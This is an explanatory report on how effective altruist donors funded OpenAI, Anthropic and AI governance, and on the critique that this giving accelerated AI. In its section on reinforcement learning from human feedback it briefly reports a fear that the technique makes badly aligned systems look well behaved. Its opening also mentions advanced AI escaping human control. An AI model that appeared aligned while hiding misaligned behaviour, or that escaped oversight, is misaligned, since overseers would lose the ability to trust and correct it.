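# How effective altruist funders changed their AI giving after being accused of speeding AI up

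## The funders and the acceleration critique

Effective altruism is a movement, dating from around 2010, whose members try to work out how money or a career can do the most good, and then act on the answer. They began mostly with global poverty. Many also came to think that advanced AI might escape human control and even cause human extinction, and that hardly anyone was working to prevent this. From 2015, donors close to the movement funded much of the early work in what became the field of AI safety. Some of the same donors also helped finance two frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models: OpenAI, through a grant in 2017, and Anthropic, through share purchases from 2021 on.

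Critics inside and outside the effective altruism movement make what is called the acceleration critique, which is that the movement's money, people and approval made advanced AI arrive sooner and so raised the risk its donors meant to lower. Several of the best-known funders spend other people's money, so judging whether anyone changed their giving because of the critique requires knowing who the donors are.

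### Whose money it is

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and the couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving's staff find and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. A commenter replying to *lukeprog's quick takes*, a thread on Open Philanthropy's grants, recalled that Good Ventures had almost never refused a recommendation, but advised readers to stop treating the two organizations as one. When a kind of grant disappears from the record, the donors may have made that choice rather than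 the staff. Coefficient Giving (2025) also reported more than $100 million from donors besides Good Ventures in 2024, and over twice that in 2025.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has distributed money since 2019, most of it from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. Several recommenders each draw a curve for every applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do depending on how much the applicant has already received. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much he wants to defer to each. Software turns the curves into proposed grants, which Tallinn can adjust. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a round with twelve recommenders and an expected total of $19.86 million. For 2026, SFF estimated a total of $20 million to $40 million, again with Tallinn as the funder. A newer fund, Lightcone Commons,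 adopted the same method in 2026 with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others.

Smaller donors could give through the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made grants to individuals and young projects. EA Funds, which housed it, counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The LTFF closed in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy donors, who then make the grants. By June 2026 it counted $266 million directed to reducing AI risk. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund.

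The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn co-founded in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, makes grants and also campaigns in its own name. Its largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It did so for most of 2022, until the exchange collapsed that November.

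Some of these funders have funded others, so adding up their totals would count some dollars twice. Open Philanthropy gave Longview early operating support, SFF's 2024 round assigned Longview $522,000, and the LTFF put money into Lightcone Commons.

### The argument and its weak points

The critique has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Faster progress in AI leaves less time to learn how to control it and to write laws for it.
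2. Effective altruists made that progress faster than it would otherwise have been.
3. The safety gained in return did not make up for the lost time.
4. Funders should therefore change what they fund.

Paul Christiano, who did early safety research at OpenAI, has disputed the premise about time. If researchers hold back while chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, somebody may then train a far larger model all at once, giving society less warning. People in the field call the unused computing power a hardware overhang. Christiano guessed, in hindsight, that avoiding an overhang mattered more than all the extra direct work safety researchers would have done had progress been slower five years earlier. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, replies that buying more chips also leads to more being made, as when Microsoft built data centres for OpenAI and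 Nvidia raised production. If so, using up the overhang partly refills it, and the disagreement depends on how much chip supply grows in response to demand.

Whether effective altruists sped AI up depends on what would have happened without them. The journalist Karen Hao reported that Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, could not persuade the company's leaders to pool their computing power for one giant language model after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. They acted only when ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. Ellen concludes that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and holds the safety-minded researchers there responsible for much of that.

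In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure explained why they were closing a Berkeley workspace for people in the field. Habryka wrote that the effective altruism movement and its neighbours had played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably had a large effect on when advanced AI would arrive. In the comments, one reader put the speed-up at around five years. Habryka gave only about a 3 percent chance that it was more than a decade, because by then hardware would have become cheap enough for somebody else to try the same things. These guesses cover a whole community, so they don't isolate the effect of any particular grant, and the share due to charitable money must be smaller than the total.

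The argument over what safety work achieved has centred on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a model's outputs and further training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Christiano and colleagues published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write down. It later helped turn raw text predictors into products. Habryka guesses that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI and so set off a surge of investment. He also feared that it would make badly aligned systems look well behaved. Christiano answers that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more abrupt change. Ellen considers the safety gained shallow, and adds that whichever company reached the market first would have had to tune its models similarly to satisfy customers and regulators. That point supports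 the critique but also weakens it, because if the tuning was coming anyway, the researchers who published the method did less to speed up AI's commercial use.

Anthropic's defenders argue more broadly that a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals more cautious. They can point to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a set of voluntary limits tied to what its models can do, which OpenAI and DeepMind soon followed with policies of their own. Ellen thinks these policies required too little and helped companies delay binding laws.

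A reader can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. That a grant mattered to a young nonprofit in 2017 is poor evidence of what a grant would do now, when frontier companies earn billions. Habryka based his own decision on sign uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether a grant does good or harm. He thought building up the field was likely enough to be harmful that he could no longer justify the money and effort, though he never claimed to know that it was.

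### Four channels, and who complains of which

Effective altruists could have sped AI up through money, skilled staff, public endorsement, or safety research that also improves products. Money pays for computers and salaries. Career advisers and training programmes direct talented people toward a company. Endorsement presents the company to recruits, investors and lawmakers as the careful one. The standard example of safety research with a commercial use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A funder can stop one of these kinds of support and continue the others, so it matters which one a critic has in mind.

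Ellen, writing in 2025, put most weight on the role of staff, pointing to Dario Amodei and the colleagues who led the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before they founded Anthropic. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer on one model, while other researchers urged smaller steps. Ellen also criticises the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours for sending engineers to Anthropic, though the only Anthropic jobs on its job board are ones with some connection to safety. Ellen argues that Open Philanthropy's grant helped OpenAI as much by endorsing it as by funding it, because the grant reassured safety researchers who had doubts about the company. Ellen openly presents the critique as one side of the argument.

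Personal ties between funders and AI companies make endorsement hard to establish. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*. Semafor's *How effective altruism led to a crisis at OpenAI* described similar ties on OpenAI's board in 2023, where one director had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. OpenAI said none of its directors were effective altruists.

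Habryka's complaint is mainly about research and endorsement. He came to believe that talk of AI risk had made people eager to build powerful AI, and that Anthropic's plan depended on outsiders trusting its leaders' character, which he felt barely able to judge.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, critics from outside the movement, focus on money and endorsement. According to the summary in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), their paper places effective altruism among seven related ideologies that they believe drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any intellectual task. They name Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried among the billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into these ideologies. That sum also includes money from people such as Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen, so it does not measure effective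 altruist grants. Gebru and Torres add that the word "safety" lets companies pose as guardians while they release unsafe products.

They propose a different remedy from Ellen's and Habryka's because they are concerned about damage to workers, marginalised groups and the environment today. They want researchers to build systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose. A donor who moved every dollar from AI companies to research on human extinction would have addressed much of Habryka's complaint but very little of theirs.

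### Where the money could go instead

Governance funding pays for research, training and advice on laws, standards and institutions for AI. In 2024, for instance, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $326,000 for Brown University's AI Governance Lab. Advocacy means trying to win a particular policy by lobbying, campaigning or persuading the public. In the same round, the fund assigned about $1.6 million to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a safety nonprofit.

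A pause campaign calls for halting the development of more capable AI until someone can show that it is safe. PauseAI, a protest group that started in 2023, campaigns for this. Independent research is AI safety research done outside the frontier companies. For example, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) tests what AI models can do, and it received a grant recommendation of $204,000 in the 2024 round. Donors can also move their money from AI to other causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* invites applications on climate change and animal welfare alongside the main round.

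### How to tell whether a change answers the critique

Three questions help establish whether a funder changed its AI giving in response to the critique: whether it stopped the old practice, whether its new grants avoid the way critics said its money sped up AI, and whether it gave the critique as a reason.

A funder may stop buying shares in a company but keep the ones it has. A grant to an independent training programme gives no money to an AI company, but the graduates may go to work at one, which is the kind of help to AI companies that Ellen cares about most. Funders turn down most of the proposals they see, for many reasons, so a refusal alone is not evidence of motive. Donors with friends or family at a company may also prefer not to say that helping it was a mistake.

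The closing of the Lightcone offices comes closer than most changes to passing all three. Habryka and Pace shut a workspace that cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors, and they gave the movement's part in speeding up AI as one of their reasons. Habryka also wrote that the collapse of FTX had given his doubts a "substantial boost". Lightcone changed its own conduct, but the activity it worried about continued. According to one commenter, the organisations that had used the office found money for a new one within weeks, from the same pool of funders.

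The LTFF, by contrast, did not close because of the acceleration critique. Its managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they had decided to step back, and that the fund should close when they left because donors had trusted them in particular. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, supports much the same kind of work.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion. Its main reason, according to a statement quoted by EA Funds, was that it expected much more money from Good Ventures and other donors in the coming years and wanted to prepare places for it to go. GiveWell had likewise listed Good Ventures' larger assets among the reasons for the earlier commitment. Here too, someone who knew only the timing might mistake the increase for a retreat from AI.

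Funders may also have moved away from AI companies for reasons unrelated to the criticism. A charitable grant adds little to a company in which Microsoft or Amazon has invested billions, so a donor looking for neglected opportunities would have gone elsewhere anyway. ChatGPT made lawmakers far more interested in AI, which raised the value of policy advice. Coefficient Giving justifies its spending on AI safety and governance by pointing to a market failure, in which companies profit from more capable AI while others bear most of the risks. A funder can accept that reasoning without believing that its own money sped up AI.

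## 2017 to 2022: Money for OpenAI and Anthropic

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit in its second year. The grant was general support, paid at $10 million a year for three years, and OpenAI could spend it as it liked. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but it got a seat on OpenAI's board for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

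Open Philanthropy's public write-up, *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), gives this partnership as the main reason for the grant, though staff also expected unrestricted money for OpenAI to do some good by itself. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and press for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), study of future policy problems, and good basic research. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal.

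Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to be close to a company that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. They thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met this description. They expected that such a company could make safety research more respectable and offer better careers to people who wanted to do it. Critics later complained that OpenAI had benefited from AI safety's good reputation.

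The grant was much larger than Open Philanthropy's others in the field, and staff expected it to surprise readers. They thought work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came within twenty years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. They distrusted plans reaching more than ten years ahead, so they preferred a position that let them respond to many situations over a bet on one line of research. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying too much of a grantee's budget, partly because people might then hold it responsible for whatever the grantee did, but OpenAI had other large donors and Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share.

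Staff planned a brief review each year and a fuller one after three. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether the partnership was tangibly helping it become one. Staff also planned to ask whether OpenAI was still among the groups most likely to make progress toward transformative AI. Anyone persuaded by the acceleration critique would count a yes to that question against renewal, because OpenAI's donors would share responsibility for its progress. The write-up doesn't list faster AI progress among the grant's possible downsides.

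Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI, which received the money. Their advice was not independent, though that doesn't make the choice wrong.

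Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found Anthropic. He defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which a commenter quoted in Remmelt Ellen's forum thread *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023). Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, but he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about AI risk than whatever company would have existed in its place. He added that the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. The transcript of his summary is garbled, but he clearly did not consider the grant one of Open Philanthropy's worse ones.

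### The purchases of Anthropic shares

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2 June 2021) counted at least nine people besides Dario and Daniela Amodei who had left OpenAI for Anthropic. Anthropic said Jaan Tallinn led the round. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in his own name, former Google head Eric Schmidt, technology investor James McClave, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder now called Polaris Ventures. Some of these investors, such as Schmidt, were outside effective altruism, so the movement's donors contributed less than the full $124 million.

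The second round, led by Sam Bankman-Fried in 2022, was much bigger. It raised $580 million, according to Semafor's *Why hot AI startup Anthropic wanted a lower valuation*. Anthropic listed Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the investors again, along with Bankman-Fried's colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, but did not list Moskovitz.

FTX bought 13.56 percent of Anthropic for a reported $500 million, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). That was about 86 percent of the money raised in the round, and it implies a value for Anthropic of roughly $3.7 billion. Amodei told the interviewer that Bankman-Fried believed in AI's progress and cared about safety, but that Amodei had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and sell him non-voting shares. Open Philanthropy could defend its $30 million to OpenAI by saying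 that the money had bought a voice in OpenAI's decisions. FTX's purchase can't be defended in the same way, because FTX paid more than sixteen times as much and got no formal voice.

People worried about AI had invested in labs before these investments. Ellen also lists early stakes that Tallinn and Elon Musk bought in DeepMind.

### Whether somebody else would have paid

The blogger Ben Hoffman attacked Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI within weeks, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). The grant equalled 3 percent of the billion dollars OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman argued that if this was too little to matter, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously the approval of a leading funder of AI safety. If the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was helping an organisation grow whose mission, in his view, increased the danger.

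One of his readers objected that OpenAI had not necessarily received the money pledged to it, so $30 million might be a significant part of what it actually had available. OpenAI's spending supports the objection. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total expenses that year were about $32 million. One $10 million instalment of the grant would have covered almost a third of that. The grant looks substantial relative to OpenAI's budget, and the 3 percent figure is misleading.

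The grant could still have made little difference if other people would have supplied the money. More than six years later, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how Open Philanthropy had used its board seat. Moskovitz replied after rereading messages from around 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company, or that its earlier donors might have given more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had even slowed AI down.

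The zero is easy to accept, because OpenAI had already been running for over a year. An anonymous commenter pointed out that most critics were making the more modest claim that OpenAI would have moved more slowly with less money, or with money on worse terms. The commenter also wondered why OpenAI would give away a board seat if it could have raised funds by giving up less. Moskovitz answered that young companies routinely give seats to their major backers. He remembered the approach from Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, as a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy could have declined without hard feelings.

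Another commenter compared research like OpenAI's to paying for draws from an urn, where a winning ball is a model impressive enough to attract large investors. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of winning. A $30 million grant buys thirty more draws. If OpenAI had no other money, its chance of at least one win would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. If it could have paid for a hundred draws without the grant, it already had a 63 percent chance, and thirty more would add between nine and ten percentage points. If it could have paid for a thousand, thirty more would add about a thousandth of a percentage point.

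The commenter conceded that the effect would be small if OpenAI had access to much more money. The argument therefore depends on how much OpenAI could have raised before it had anything spectacular to show. Moskovitz thought it could have raised enough. Its first backers had promised up to a billion dollars, and it needed only another $30 million, at any valuation, to keep going. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI company that did only research for most of its existence, and had seen investors fund it on the strength of a good story and modest results. The commenter thought frontier research was messier than that.

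Moskovitz is more convincing about whether OpenAI would have survived without the grant than about how fast it would have moved. In the most likely alternative he describes, OpenAI would have become a for-profit company earlier. It might then have raised large sums sooner, in which case the grant did slow it down. But it might also have raised less, because it would have had weaker results to show investors. Moskovitz was also defending his own funding, and he relied partly on messages that other people can't check.

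Tallinn makes a similar claim about Anthropic, though the evidence supports it less well. Replying to Ellen's 2025 essay, he wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher price. In his view, the founders simply did not want venture capitalists' interest in profit to shape their early plans.

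Other people remember the founders struggling to raise money. According to 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), an interview with an early investor, 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned the company down. Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) describes venture capitalists as unconvinced in 2021, when Anthropic had no public product and no revenue. Most traditional firms still stayed away after ChatGPT appeared, until Spark Capital led a $450 million round in May 2023. Forbes says Dario Amodei had raised $1.1 billion from billionaires before that. This is more than the $704 million in the two rounds described above, so the Forbes figure may be inaccurate.

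Anthropic would probably have started without money from effective altruist funders, since Schmidt was willing to back it, but quite possibly with less money. FTX's $500 million looks especially hard to replace because most professional investors were staying away at the time. Investors who said yes are likely to emphasize how many others refused, but the refusals did happen. Tallinn has a reason to believe that his money changed nothing, and his account of what would have happened without it is conjecture.

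Money that sped up Anthropic did not necessarily speed up AI as a whole, however. ChatGPT came out before Anthropic had released a chatbot. Without Anthropic, some of its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and built models there. If the early money did hasten advanced AI, it probably did so mostly after 2022, by helping create a second strong competitor. By then the early backers' money was a small part of Anthropic's total funding. According to Big Technology, Amazon later invested $8 billion and Google $3 billion.

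### Staff and approval

In Ellen's thread, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that people with effective altruist motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The effect of the $30 million seemed tiny to him by comparison, because their work was worth so much more. He said his guess was higher than those of most people he talked to, and he gave no calculation for it. Another commenter, NickLaing, was surprised that hiring these people rather than others could matter so much.

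At most, some of these people joined OpenAI because of the grant. According to Big Technology, Dario Amodei joined in 2016, the year before the grant, and later had 50 to 60 percent of the company's computing power for GPT-3. Christiano was also at OpenAI already when Open Philanthropy made the grant. Greenblatt himself noted that the grant was not the reason most of these people worked there. If the grant did add staff, it was probably because people saw it as the endorsement that Ellen complains about.

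Hoffman had predicted this in 2017. He worried less about people who already followed AI safety than about newcomers. He expected that a year later they would see OpenAI among the organisations Open Philanthropy funded to reduce AI risk and conclude that the experts approved. Several readers were unpersuaded. One asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, saying it had famous founders and was attracting all the talent it wanted. Another said they had never met anyone who trusted OpenAI more because of the grant. These readers wrote roughly a month after the announcement, too early to see whether Hoffman was right.

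When Anthropic looked for its first investors in 2021, this worry led at least one person to refuse. Anthropic invited Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had proposed an early form of digital money, to buy shares in the first round, at a valuation of about $1 billion. He declined because he did not want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea for safety, or that its leaders were likely to be careful enough. He based his opinion of Dario Amodei's views partly on a private document by Amodei called "The Big Blob of Compute". Anthropic had also invited a number of other people from effective altruism and neighbouring circles, and Dai thought it was apparently seeking their implicit endorsement.

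Dai had considered the kinder explanation that Anthropic wanted investors who would hold it to account. But as he remembered it, people like him would have invested through a separate company whose manager held all the votes and was not known for worrying about AI. Anthropic's side said this was common among start-ups. This did not reassure Dai, who knew of other arrangements that pass votes on to the investors. He also feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Somebody later asked him whether he regretted missing a return of about 350 times his money. He did not, partly because he found it hard to name recipients he was confident would not do more harm than good with such a fortune.

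One commenter thought Dai could have bought the shares and criticised the company in public, since his stake would have been so small next to the other money that refusing to invest did not hurt the founders. Another replied that early investors are much harder to replace than later ones, and that most of Anthropic's first employees joined because people concerned with safety seemed to endorse it, so much of the company's value depended on that endorsement. This commenter added that companies tend to keep critical investors out of later rounds, and that a shareholder who campaigns for strict laws may be acting against his own financial interests.

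Tallinn, whose policy is to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on safety, partly agrees. He has said that the danger of signalling approval made him hesitate, and that he discussed it at the time with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. He also thinks it plausible, though unclear, that pointing to sympathetic investors helped Anthropic to recruit. He still led Anthropic's first round in 2021, when the objection to endorsing AI companies was at least four years old, and he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused.

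Hard evidence on recruitment is scarce. One forum participant compiled lists of people working on AI safety within effective altruism and estimated that Anthropic employed about 55 percent of them, weighted by talent, but another doubted the figure. Even if it is right, it doesn't show how many joined Anthropic because its investors led them to trust it and how many joined because it paid for the research they wanted to do.

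### A slightly faster race for a more careful company

Defenders of the OpenAI grant can admit that it sped AI up a little and still think it was worth making. NickLaing had argued in Ellen's thread that if the grant contributed even 0.001 percent to speeding up the race between AI companies, it might have done more harm than good. Greenblatt replied that making the race 0.001 percent faster would be an amazingly good trade if the grant also made OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment. NickLaing liked the argument but guessed that a 0.1 percent speedup would outweigh the same benefit, though he said a decent counterargument might change his mind.

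These percentages are easier to judge as lengths of time. When Open Philanthropy's staff spoke of AI coming soon, they had a period of twenty years in mind. If advanced AI would otherwise have arrived twenty years after the grant, and a race that is 1 percent faster takes 1 percent less time, then speeding up the race by 0.001 percent would bring AI a little under two hours sooner, and speeding it up by 0.1 percent would bring it about a week sooner.

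Let *d* be the time lost, and let *k* be the lost time that one extra percentage point of focus on alignment would make up for. Five points make up for 5*k*, so the grant did good if 5*k* is greater than *d*, and harm if it is smaller. The table gives the smallest *k* that would justify the grant for several sizes of speed-up. Two of its rows assume, for illustration, that the grant was responsible for 1 percent of the effect Greenblatt ascribed to staff.

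| Speed-up caused by the grant | Time lost | What each point of focus must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percent, Greenblatt's example | 1.8 hours | 21 minutes |
| 1 percent of a six-month staff effect | 1.8 days | 9 hours |
| 0.1 percent, NickLaing's reply | 7.3 days | 1.5 days |
| 1 percent of a three-year staff effect | 11 days | 2.2 days |
| The whole of a six-month staff effect | 6 months | 37 days |
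| The whole of a three-year staff effect | 3 years | 219 days |

The two men may disagree less than they seem to. Someone who thinks a point of focus on alignment is worth six hours should approve of the first trade, as Greenblatt does, and reject the trade at 0.1 percent, as NickLaing does. That person should reject the grant if it speeds AI up by more than thirty hours, or about 0.017 percent. Greenblatt warned that the answer was very sensitive to the numbers, and said he thought the true speed-up was far more than 0.001 percent. Yet he called the grant quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had made. To hold both views, he has to believe that focus on alignment is worth a great deal of time, or that the grant raised it by much more than 5 percent.

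Nobody can measure the speed-up, because there is no OpenAI without the grant to compare against. A difference of hours or days would also be too small to detect among the other things that affect when a company finishes a model. Staff may have mattered far more, but estimating their effect would require working out who would have worked elsewhere without the grant and who would have replaced them.

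The gain in focus is also hard to measure, since it has no agreed unit. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power for alignment, and one participant in the same thread thought this showed that the grant had worked. Another pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. The computing power used to train models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, a fifth of its 2023 computing power would be less than a tenth of a percent of what it had in 2027. Even if the promise was a large shift, it is unclear how much of it to credit to a board member who had left two years earlier. Moskovitz conceded that it is hard to show what difference any one director made, and he was unsure how much anyone could legally make public.

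The formula also treats every lost day as equally harmful. A day lost in 2018, when few people were working on AI safety, may matter less than a day lost just before a dangerous system appears. And if Christiano is right that slower progress would have ended in a more sudden jump, some of the lost days did no harm. The value of Open Philanthropy's board seat is similarly hard to estimate because it depended on a few moments when a director's vote might be decisive, such as November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he returned within days.

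### If approval mattered more than money

The money may have made little difference to how fast AI advanced, while approval and staff made more. This seems more likely for OpenAI than for Anthropic, whose first backers were harder to replace. A funder who believes this should stop judging a grant's potential harm by its size. A well-known donor's name on a list of investors may help a company recruit whether the donor invested one million dollars or fifty. Buying shares anonymously from an existing shareholder would signal much less approval and give the company no new money.

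Refusing to invest also has limited effect if the refusal stays private. Dai kept his name off Anthropic's list of investors, but he seems to have said nothing publicly about turning the company down until 2023, because his opinion of Amodei came from a private document and he thought it bad manners to discuss it. During those two years, an engineer considering a job at Anthropic could see who had invested but couldn't know who had refused. Similarly, a funder who quietly stops supporting a company leaves others with the impression that the funder still approves of it.

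Ellen has suggested that investors who expect others to supply the money anyway should publish their concerns about a company before they buy. Engineers could then weigh those concerns, and the company's leaders would know what critics were watching for. But if the commenter who answered Dai's critic is right about how companies treat investors who speak against them, an investor who did this might lose the chance to buy in later rounds. A donor who invests in order to give away the returns could then have less to give.

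A funder has less control over where people work than over the use of its own name, since graduates of the independent programmes it pays for may still join an AI company. Greenblatt guesses that their work there could easily have a larger effect than the $30 million. To check this, a donor would need to know where the people it trained went to work, what they did there, and whether they would have gone there without the training.

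## 2022 to 2025: The growth of governance funding

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days later. AI safety lost one of its largest funders just before lawmakers began asking for advice about AI.

The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, according to its grants database. Open Philanthropy's database shows about $73 million for all of 2022. Neither figure includes spending by AI companies, universities or individual donors. The Future Fund's total may be too high, because some grantees never received what it had promised them. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that it had invited these grantees to apply for funding.

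Open Philanthropy's staff had expected the Future Fund eventually to give away tens of billions of dollars. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, called that prediction very wrong in hindsight. The fund's collapse more than halved the money they expected for work on global catastrophic risks, Open Philanthropy's category for AI, pandemics and similar dangers. Most of the money they removed from their forecasts was money the fund had not yet given out.

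The forecast still affected their plans. By default, staff assume that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the money in it, because the best projects get money first. On this assumption, halving a field's funding doubles the value of the next dollar, and the collapse made an extra dollar for catastrophic risks more than twice as useful.

Open Philanthropy's available assets also fell by about half during 2022, largely because the price of Meta shares dropped. By March 2024 they had regained about half of the loss. Open Philanthropy had paused new commitments on catastrophic risks, but it lifted the pause early in 2023 and decided to roughly double this spending over the next few years. It also set a stricter standard for such grants, to avoid what Berger called the "rashness and profligacy" of the FTX period. Meanwhile it cut its giving to GiveWell's recommended charities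 from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year. Berger explained that many global health grants were close to the minimum standard, so a small rise in the standard ruled out a lot of them. Grants on catastrophic risks varied much more, and the best were still far above the standard.

ChatGPT made governments willing to consider policies they had ignored. In 2023, Britain held an international summit on AI safety, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and US senators held listening sessions with technology executives. Berger took the new laws, meetings and government safety institutes as signs that policy work could now achieve more. He wrote that AI risk was getting plenty of attention but still little money from other philanthropists.

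### Governance before and after 2022

Open Philanthropy was already spending heavily on governance before 2022. From 2019 to 2021 it gave $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). That averages about $32 million a year, slightly more than its total giving to OpenAI. The first of this money arrived before the three-year OpenAI grant ended. CSET also covers other technologies, but its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says it quickly became the world's largest research organisation working on AI policy.

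In an early account of its governance grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that relatively few people in the field shared its focus on transformative AI. It found this understandable because the subject was speculative and beyond most people's planning horizon. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, was one group that shared this focus. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* records a $450,000 grant in May 2020, intended to pay for visits by three researchers. Open Philanthropy then gave GovAI about $2.5 million over two years, partly to train newcomers, and Open Philanthropy's *GovAI General Support 2024* records another $2.5 million.

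Other grants paid for people to work inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and helps them find one- or two-year posts in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. Open Philanthropy supplied its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy also gave $16 million that year to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has long advised the US government on defence. That figure comes from a 2024 letter to RAND by Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee.

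| When | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | CSET | $97 million | Nearly all of its funding |
| May 2020 | GovAI | $450,000 | Visiting researchers |
| After May 2020 | GovAI | $2.5 million | Two years of research and training |
| At its founding | Horizon | $2.9 million | Start-up costs |
| 2023 | Horizon | $11.8 million | Support from Good Ventures |
| 2023 | RAND | $16 million | Work on risks from advanced AI |
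| 2024 | GovAI | $2.5 million | General support |
| February 2025 | GovAI | $3.4 million | General support and field-building |
| Around early 2025 | Oxford AI Governance Initiative | $5.4 million | Governance research |

Adding up these rows would not give a yearly total for governance, because some grants cover several years and the list is incomplete. A total is also hard to get from Open Philanthropy's own database, which files governance and technical research together under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". According to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), the database also generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures.

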